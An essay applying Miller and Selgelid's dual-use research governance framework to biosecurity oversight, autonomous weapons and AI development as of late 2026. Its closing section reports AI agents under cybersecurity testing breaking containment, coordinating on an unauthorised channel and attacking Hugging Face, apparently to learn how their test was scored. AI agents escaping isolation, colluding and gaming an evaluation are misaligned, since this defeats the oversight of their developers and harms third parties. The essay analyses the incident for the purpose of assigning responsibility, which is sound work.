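| Training | Voluntary | Voluntary, but encouraged | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Personnel checks | None | None | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Publication | Researchers and editors decide | Researchers and editors decide | Researchers and editors decide | Authority decides | Government decides |

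In the two institutional systems, a university decides through its institutional biosafety committee. Firms and government laboratories make their own decisions on research and publication.

Miller and Selgelid reject leaving these decisions entirely to individual scientists. The history of unethical experiments on people shows that scientists do not always govern themselves well, and their careers depend on publishing. Scientists also lack information. The danger of the mousepox paper depended largely on whether terrorists could get smallpox, perhaps from old Soviet stocks, and governments keep secret what they know about this. Finally, leaving the decisions to scientists would prevent governments from fulfilling their duty to protect people's lives.

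Purely institutional control is better but has no licensing, personnel checks or compulsory training. Miller and Selgelid see no advantage that makes up for this, since adding government regulation would preserve nearly as much academic freedom. They reject government control because a government, though it has the best security information, is likely to give security too much weight and to extend its own power. It may also want dangerous research to continue in secret.

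Miller and Selgelid consider both remaining systems feasible and ethically justifiable, but say that each needs a more detailed design before anyone can choose between them. One is an independent authority of scientists, security experts and ethicists, which would have the right expertise and less reason to favour either science or security. Institutional biosafety committees would deal with most cases and refer the hard ones to it. But the authority would cost money and reduce academic freedom, and scientists might avoid important fields if they could finish their work and only then learn that they were not allowed to publish it.

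Miller and Selgelid's arguments support the independent authority more than this suggests, at least on publication. Institutional control with government regulation leaves university researchers and journal editors to decide what to publish. Miller and Selgelid admit that training would not give these researchers and editors access to classified information. They suggest that governments could give security advice to the biosafety committees, but the committees do not decide on publication in this system. Even with better training, the mousepox scientists would have had to guess how easily a terrorist could obtain smallpox. Under the independent authority, they would have had to submit their unexpected result for review before publishing it.

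The six decisions could be divided among different bodies. Institutional committees could continue to approve experiments, while an independent authority decided only whether and how to publish first-tier findings. Far fewer scientists would risk losing a publication, and those who lost one could receive the money or medals that Miller and Selgelid suggest as compensation.

### The case for self-regulation

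In another chapter of Rappert and Selgelid, the bioethicist David Resnik is more hopeful about scientists' ability to regulate themselves. He cites Miller and Selgelid for much of the case against self-regulation, including the points about expertise and vested interests, but thinks government restrictions could seriously damage science.

Resnik's best example is research that transfers DNA into micro-organisms. In the early 1970s people feared that a "superbug" would escape from a laboratory. Leading scientists met at Asilomar in California in 1975, recommended precautions and called for a voluntary halt to the riskiest experiments. The field has had an excellent safety record since. He contrasts this with experiments on people. From 1932 to 1972 American researchers observed the effects of untreated syphilis in black men without telling them they were in a study, and took steps to keep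 them from getting penicillin. Congress responded to such abuses with legislation. Resnik expects governments to legislate on dual-use research too if scientists fail to act first.

However, the Asilomar example does not support self-regulation alone. Before the meeting, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, had formed an advisory committee, which later issued guidelines and recommended that institutions set up biosafety committees. This is closer to institutional control with government support. Also, the main fear was of an accident, which biologists can assess better than a terrorist's plans.

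Resnik's own evidence on journals is discouraging. He and his colleagues surveyed a random sample of biomedical journals, and only 7.7 per cent of the 155 that replied had a written dual-use policy. Some editors had never heard the term "dual use". The editor of *Science* said publicly that he would have published the 1918 flu research even if the US advisory board had voted against it. *Awareness of the dual-use dilemma in scientific research* (Flores-Coronado, Alanis-Valdez and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2014 study of 216 journals from four Latin American countries, which found that none of the journals had a dual-use policy.

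Resnik is more persuasive about institutional committees. They already exist, know how to handle ethical questions and can reach the officials responsible. But he admits that they miss some research, such as a study of how someone might poison the American milk supply, which involved no germs, animals or human subjects in a laboratory. Salloch (2018), in *The dual use of research ethics committees*, reports that the German Ethics Council recommended a national law, while the national academy of sciences and the main research funder preferred to extend the work of research ethics committees. Salloch concludes that professional self-governance falls short.

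### American rules in late 2026

The United States has moved towards more government control. In May 2024 it issued a policy that combined lists of dangerous germs with institutional review and federal oversight. The policy was due to take effect in May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens*. That month, however, an executive order paused gain-of-function funding and called for a new policy instead.

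The United States Government (2026) issued the replacement, its *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, on 20 July 2026. The policy prohibits federal funding for the most dangerous work. It applies to research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, such as making a germ deadlier or a vaccine less effective, if the outcome could seriously harm society.

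In less clear cases, scientists first assess their own proposals, and a committee of at least five experts at their institution helps weigh the risks and benefits. A single national review body then makes a recommendation, and the funding agency decides. Agencies had until mid-October 2026 to establish the review body and have until mid-January 2027 to issue their guidance. The 2025 suspension remains in force until both the guidance and the reviews are in place.

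The national review body resembles Miller and Selgelid's independent authority in its membership, which must cover ethics and security as well as biology. But the funding agencies create it, officials sit on it, and it can only make recommendations. The system is therefore closer to government control, with institutional committees doing the first review. The policy does not cite Miller and Selgelid, so the resemblance does not show that they influenced it.

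Publication is the main exception to government control. The policy merely suggests that journals consider stricter review, although a funding agency can impose conditions on how scientists share information. If the mousepox study had been done in America under this policy, it might well have passed the first review, because the policy does not count outcomes that experts consider possible but highly unlikely. Once the virus proved lethal, the scientists would probably have had to stop and report the result within 24 hours. This is better than a rule that considers only the results scientists seek. But by then they would have had the dangerous knowledge, and unless their funding conditions covered publication, they and a journal could still have decided to publish.

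Private research is another gap. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) explains that no overarching federal law governs laboratory safety and security, although one programme controls who may possess certain germs and toxins. Under the 2026 policy, institutions that receive federal money for life sciences must look for dangerous work that they fund privately, while institutions without federal money are only encouraged to follow similar procedures. The government acknowledges that stopping all such research would require legislation. The rules are therefore weakest for private research, where commercial competition, the first of Miller's collective-action problems, operates.

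The *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), a bill that a U.S. Senate committee sent to the full Senate in September 2025, would create something closer to an independent authority. A nine-member board would review proposed federal funding for life sciences research. Its members would be an executive director who is a life scientist, five other life scientists, two security experts and a biosafety expert. All would have security clearances, and the president could remove them only for reasons such as neglect of duty or misconduct.

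The bill reserves no place on the board for an ethicist, although Selgelid complains in *Governance of Dual-Use Research* that scientists and security experts have dominated the debate. The board would also have a narrower task than the authority Miller and Selgelid propose, which would control publication as well as research and cover work without federal funding.

### Rules that stop at the border

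Flores-Coronado and colleagues report that China passed a Biosecurity Law in 2020, which provides a statutory basis for governing biological research. China has also set up a national expert committee on the safety of biotechnology research. A statute can cover laboratories regardless of who funds them, which American funding conditions mostly cannot do. But Miller mentions China as a country where officials may decide what government laboratories study and publish, and he and Selgelid would object to giving officials that much control.

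All five 2007 systems are national, as are the American and Chinese rules. This is a serious limitation if Miller is right that competing states cannot be relied on to regulate adequately. Under the US policy, the government refuses to fund research in "countries of concern" and encourages other governments to end dangerous gain-of-function research, but it cannot make them do so.

International bodies are poorly placed to oversee dual-use research. Miller and Selgelid point out that the Biological Weapons Convention, unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention, has no organisation to check that countries comply. *Antipodal Biosecurity*, a comparison of American and Australian oversight, leaves the governance of research to individual states, arguing that the World Health Organization lacks both the resources and the will to do it. An independent authority in each country could still reduce the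 competitive pressure on that country's firms and universities by holding them all to the same rules. It would have much less effect on rivalry between states, because each authority would have to follow the regulations of a government that wants its own laboratories to stay ahead.

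## Applying the framework to cyber-technology and artificial intelligence

Miller and Selgelid wrote about biology, where an attacker usually needs a particular germ and the skill to work with it. Software is different because people can copy it at almost no cost and use the same program for many purposes. Miller extended the framework to cyber-technology in his 2018 book, and other writers have since applied it, or a similar one, to AI.

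### Chemicals, nuclear energy and computers

Miller co-wrote the book's chapters on these fields. The chapter on the chemical industry, written with Jonas Feltes, covers past, present and future threats. Both Islamic State and the Assad government in Syria used chemical weapons. The chapter discusses a "web of prevention", in which scientists, companies and governments each take some of the precautions. The nuclear chapter, written with Behnam Taebi, considers the responsibility of individual scientists and the collective-action problems in the industry. Nuclear science is perhaps the clearest case of dual use, since it led both to cheap electricity and to the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

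The chapter on cyber-technology, written with the computer scientist Terry Bossomaier, examines computer viruses, autonomous robots and encryption. Miller counts cyber weapons among weapons of mass destruction and gives the example of an attack that disables life support systems in hospitals.

The three technologies fit the definition of dual use to different degrees. The 2013 definition excludes a computer virus written to cause damage, because it is a weapon. But research on how viruses spread is dual use if it is meant to stop them and an attacker could learn from it. The software that lets a delivery drone find its way and recognise objects could also guide an armed drone. Encryption protects bank accounts and private messages, but criminals also use it in ransomware, which locks people's files until they pay. Most ransomware attacks are closer to theft than to mass destruction, so encryption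 meets the requirement of very great harm only if an attack could shut down something like a hospital or a power grid.

Miller and Bossomaier later wrote a longer book, *Cybersecurity, Ethics and Collective Responsibility* (2024). Miller has since drawn on it to discuss the "black box" problem, which is that even the designers of an AI system may not understand how it works. This makes it harder to say what they could have foreseen.

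### Autonomous weapons

Once activated, a lethal autonomous weapon can find, identify and attack a target without further human help. It is not dual use under the 2013 definition, because its designers intend it as a weapon. The part of Miller's earlier work that still applies is the theory of collective responsibility.

Miller (2025) gives the example of a drone strike. A soldier reports a man who seems to be burying a bomb, and a drone sends back close-up pictures. Analysts conclude that he is a terrorist laying a bomb, their commander gives the order, and an operator fires. The analysts' work is a joint epistemic action, because they act together to find something out. Everyone involved is jointly responsible for the killing, even if only the commander is accountable under the army's rules.

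Miller argues that AI could not take over these people's moral responsibilities. A machine cannot recognise innocence or mercy, and can only follow physical stand-ins for moral rules, such as an instruction to shoot only at armed figures in light blue uniforms who are not close to anyone else. War is also unlike chess, which has fixed rules and a known board. Whether an attack would harm too many civilians depends partly on what is at stake in the battle, and that is a moral judgement. People must therefore keep control, and weapons differ in how much control they allow:

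- With a human in the loop, the weapon cannot fire unless a person decides that it should.
- With a human on the loop, the weapon can fire without that decision, but a person can override it.
- With a human out of the loop, nobody can override the weapon once it is active.

Miller would prohibit weapons with a human out of the loop, and finds it hard to see why anyone would design one without an override. One possible reason is that an enemy can jam the radio link an override depends on. Armies will therefore be tempted to build such weapons, though this does not show that they are acceptable.

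Miller thinks armies should use a weapon with a human in the loop where one would suffice. Otherwise, a human on the loop may be enough. The easiest case is when people have the time and information to judge each target. A harder case is a warship under attack from a squadron of aircraft, with no civilians nearby. The crew cannot judge each aircraft, but they can decide whether to start the automatic defence and can stop it at any time. The hardest case is a single attacker about to drop a hugely destructive bomb on a city. Someone could physically override the defensive weapon but would not have time to make an informed decision, and civilians near the attacker might die. Miller calls the last two cases moral dilemmas and says using the weapon could be justified in either, depending on the circumstances.

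In the case of the single attacker, the override adds hardly any human control, because the operator cannot know whether to use it. If the weapon is justified here, it must be because of the size of the threat and the care commanders took before deploying it. But then the distinction between human-on-the-loop and human-out-of-the-loop weapons matters less than the prohibition suggests.

Some people argue that weapons that learn are too unpredictable to control. Miller replies that control is a matter of degree. An army could prevent a weapon from learning during a mission, give it a short range and little firepower, and use it only where there are no civilians. In *Collective Moral Responsibility, Institutionalisation and Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)*, a policy note for an international commission set up by the Dutch government, Miller (2025) writes that Ukraine could well be justified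 in using a small autonomous weapon against invading soldiers, but that using a nuclear-armed one would be unconscionable.

Leaders who knew, or should have known, that a weapon was unpredictable are still responsible for the results of deploying it. Miller adds that designers and manufacturers who knew share this responsibility. Armies can also create roles with clear duties, so that someone is legally as well as morally accountable.

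### What writers on AI have borrowed

Ethicists have applied Miller's web of prevention to AI text generators, which can produce fake news cheaply. Possible precautions include training researchers, having committees review risky projects, controlling the release of models and teaching the public to recognise false stories. None is reliable on its own. In 2019 OpenAI released its text generator GPT-2 in stages so that it could watch for misuse, but two master's students reproduced the largest version and put their copy online before OpenAI released the original.

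Other work on AI uses the term "dual use" but draws less on Miller and Selgelid. Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023), in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, cite Selgelid only for the point that scientists may not be competent to judge security risks. Their main source is the US biosecurity advisory board's list of seven categories of worrying research, which they adapt to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. For example, they replace research that makes a vaccine less effective with research that outpaces fact-checking and other defences against false content.

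Some of the parallels are loose. A germ's host range is the set of species it can infect, but Grinbaum and Adomaitis match it with the falling cost of language models, which increases the number of possible attackers, not victims. A bigger problem is their conclusion that research on language models in general is of concern. Miller and Selgelid list particular experiments for review, but a reviewer cannot tell where to look first from a list that covers the whole field. Grinbaum and Adomaitis do not want to ban the research, and they value the "of concern" label partly because it would make politicians take AI seriously. They also admit that biological rules rely heavily on government funding, which the main AI companies do not need.

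*Thorny Roses* (Kaffee, Arora and colleagues, 2023) is about natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language. It cites Resnik's reply to Miller and Selgelid but not their original article. Even so, its definition of dual use is close to Miller's. The definition covers malicious reuse of work done without harmful intent. It leaves out unintended harms, such as sexist translations, and tools whose main use is harmful. But it does not require the harm to be very great, so it would include many cases that Miller considers trivial.

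Kaffee and colleagues' survey suggests that researchers worry about misuse more than they act on it. Of the 48 people who completed it, 77 per cent said that dual use was somewhat or very important to their research, but only 46 per cent thought about it often or always, and nearly a third took no steps to prevent misuse. The sample is small, mostly European and North American, and probably weighted towards people who already cared about dual use, so the true level of concern may be lower. Kaffee and colleagues also propose a checklist of eight questions, such as whether governments or companies could use the work for surveillance and whether an ethics board has reviewed it. The checklist is quick to complete, but half of its questions are about whether particular kinds of misuse are possible, and none is about how likely misuse is.

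More recent work takes a similar approach. In *Assessing dual use risks in AI research*, Brenneis (2025) argues for checks early in a project because AI is hard to govern later, and gives research ethics committees an important role, much as Miller and Selgelid use institutional biosafety committees. In *Conceptualizing dual use*, Hähnel proposes classifying risks along three dimensions and asks whether dual use is a property of a technology or a problem for research ethics.

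### Does AI need a different analysis?

Trusilo and Danks (2024), in *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility*, argue that older accounts of dual use do not necessarily work for AI, because AI multiplies the power of other technologies. Aircraft technology can make a missile fly, but it cannot help design a better missile, combine data from many sensors to find a target, or coordinate a large attack, as AI can. They describe a military assistant that the company Palantir built on a freely available language model, although there is no evidence that the model's developers intended it for war.

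This is a good reason not to rely on a list of dangerous AI experiments, because almost any advance in AI might make some weapon more effective. It is less persuasive as a claim that AI is unique. Electricity and ordinary computers also improved nearly every other technology, so AI may differ from them only in degree.

Some AI cases also fit the older analysis well. Trusilo and Danks mention researchers at a drug discovery firm who showed in 2022 that their AI model could design 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours. The firm's purpose was good, but somebody else could use the same ability to cause great harm. As with a published biology paper, an attacker would still have to make the substance, so the number of designs is a poor guide to the number of usable weapons.

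Trusilo and Danks hold developers responsible for reasonably foreseeable uses, whether or not the developers foresaw them. Someone who throws a rock at a person's head cannot avoid blame by refusing to think about where it will land. This view is close to the no means to harm principle, though Trusilo and Danks cite neither Miller nor Selgelid. But they think it foreseeable that armies and armed groups will use almost any civilian AI. Miller and Selgelid would add that a military purpose can be good. If Ukraine uses commercial facial recognition to identify dead soldiers, the company that made it has not obviously done anything wrong. The no means to harm principle is a narrower and more useful test because it applies to great and intentional harm.

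To reduce their responsibility, developers should take three measures:

- They should compare how well experts and non-experts perform with an AI system, for example by asking students and military commanders to plan an operation.
- They should put hidden watermarks in the model itself and in what it produces, so that investigators can trace misuse to its source.
- They should monitor their systems for use in conflicts and report it through a system that the government runs.

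The testing is probably the most valuable of these. Marris and her colleagues objected that discussions of dual use ignore the practical skill an attacker needs. Testing could measure how far AI makes up for missing skill, which would help estimate the probability of misuse that Miller and Selgelid's calculation requires.

The watermarks and monitoring have clearer limits. Trusilo and Danks imagine a company that finds its watermark in election disinformation and then restricts access to its model. This would stop culprits who were using the company's own service, but not those who had already downloaded a copy. A watermark in the model also helps only investigators who can obtain the model. Trusilo and Danks dismiss worries about privacy on the ground that companies already sell users' data, but this does not show that further monitoring would be harmless.

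In *When Intent Isn't Enough* (May 2026), Williams-Jones criticised a different habit, that of judging research by the researchers' intentions. Developers made contact-tracing apps during the Covid-19 pandemic to protect public health, but the apps also raised fears of long-term surveillance. Researchers, funders and governments each see part of the risk, and none controls what happens to a technology as it moves between settings. Williams-Jones therefore asks who can notice a risk and whether they can act on it.

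This is a fair criticism of an ethics review that considers only the researchers' aims. It does not apply to Miller and Selgelid, who are concerned with well-intentioned work that helps someone else do harm. Their account also guards against the danger that people who share responsibility may each leave the problem to the others. Miller holds that people who are jointly responsible for an outcome are each individually responsible for it.

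### The six decisions at an AI company

Miller and Selgelid's six decisions can also be applied to a leading AI developer in late 2026, although this illustration is not their own.

| Decision | A rough equivalent for an AI developer |
|---|---|
| Whether research is permissible | Whether to train a more capable model or use AI to speed up AI research |
| Physical security | Preventing theft of the model and keeping it contained during tests |
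| Licensing of dual-use technology | Controlling who may run the largest computing centres |
| Training | Teaching staff to anticipate misuse |
| Personnel checks | Vetting people who can copy or alter the model |
| Publication | Whether to release the model, the methods and evidence about what it can do |

Developers still make most of these decisions themselves. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote its own safety policy with a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, and itself announced in an amended securities filing in November 2026 that it had met the threshold. Governments also have some power. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026), the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models and restrict their sale since August. The arrangement is therefore somewhere between purely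 institutional control and institutional control with government regulation.

Licensing would have to work differently than it does in nuclear energy. Grinbaum and Adomaitis point out that uranium and plutonium are rare and international bodies monitor them, whereas small organisations can reproduce a language model. A licence for the largest computing centres would be easier to enforce than a licence for models, but it would do nothing about models people have already downloaded.

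The framework is most helpful for decisions about publication. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, had access to internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could accelerate other developers.

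The redaction partly matches what Miller and Selgelid recommend, since the public learned the finding and a trusted group saw the details. But they would limit such secrecy to first-tier results, which someone could misuse directly. Evidence about how to speed up AI research looks more like second-tier material, because a rival would need to do much more work to produce anything dangerous. The rival would also probably not intend great harm, so the "no means to harm" principle gives the redaction little support. A better argument for the redaction is that publication could intensify the race between developers.

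That argument may be right, but Anthropic also has a commercial reason to keep its methods from competitors, and outsiders cannot tell how much each reason influenced its decision. METR saw the evidence but did not have the final say on publishing it. An independent authority would see the evidence and decide what to publish, so it could release anything Anthropic was withholding only to protect its business.

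The race is a collective-action problem because a developer that slows down for safety may lose its place to one that does not. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed in November that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick.

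As with Miller's rivalry between firms, a limit would have to bind everyone, and it would work only if developers could not cheat. In December, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), publishing the company's figures and offering to collaborate. Kaplan also argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. If so, a developer could formally comply with the limit while its models became more dangerous, and careful developers would again be at a disadvantage. Someone would also have to judge whether each developer's safeguards were adequate, and Miller and Selgelid's objections to letting scientists judge their own work apply equally to companies.

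### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and published its findings in August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

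The agents' hacking ability is dual-use technology, since it could help a company find its own weaknesses or help a criminal exploit them. But the break-in was not an instance of dual use on Miller's 2013 definition, because no malevolent person used the agents for a harmful purpose. Miller would not count the agents themselves as the secondary users, because he holds that AI systems have no intentions. Someone who believes they do have intentions would still have to show that the agents meant to cause great harm, and METR's findings suggest they did not.

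A wider definition, such as the one Grinbaum and Adomaitis suggest, might include the case because it covers negligent as well as malevolent use. Miller's 2018 book also appears to include culpable negligence. The break-in would then count if OpenAI had been seriously careless and the possible harm was large enough. It resembles a pathogen's escape from a laboratory more than a theft by terrorists. Better containment might have prevented it, but vetting staff and withholding publications would not have.

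Collective responsibility applies whichever definition one prefers. Miller's reasoning about leaders who deploy unpredictable weapons would make the people who designed, approved and ran OpenAI's test jointly responsible for the break-in if they could have foreseen something like it. California sued OpenAI in November, claiming that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, 2026).
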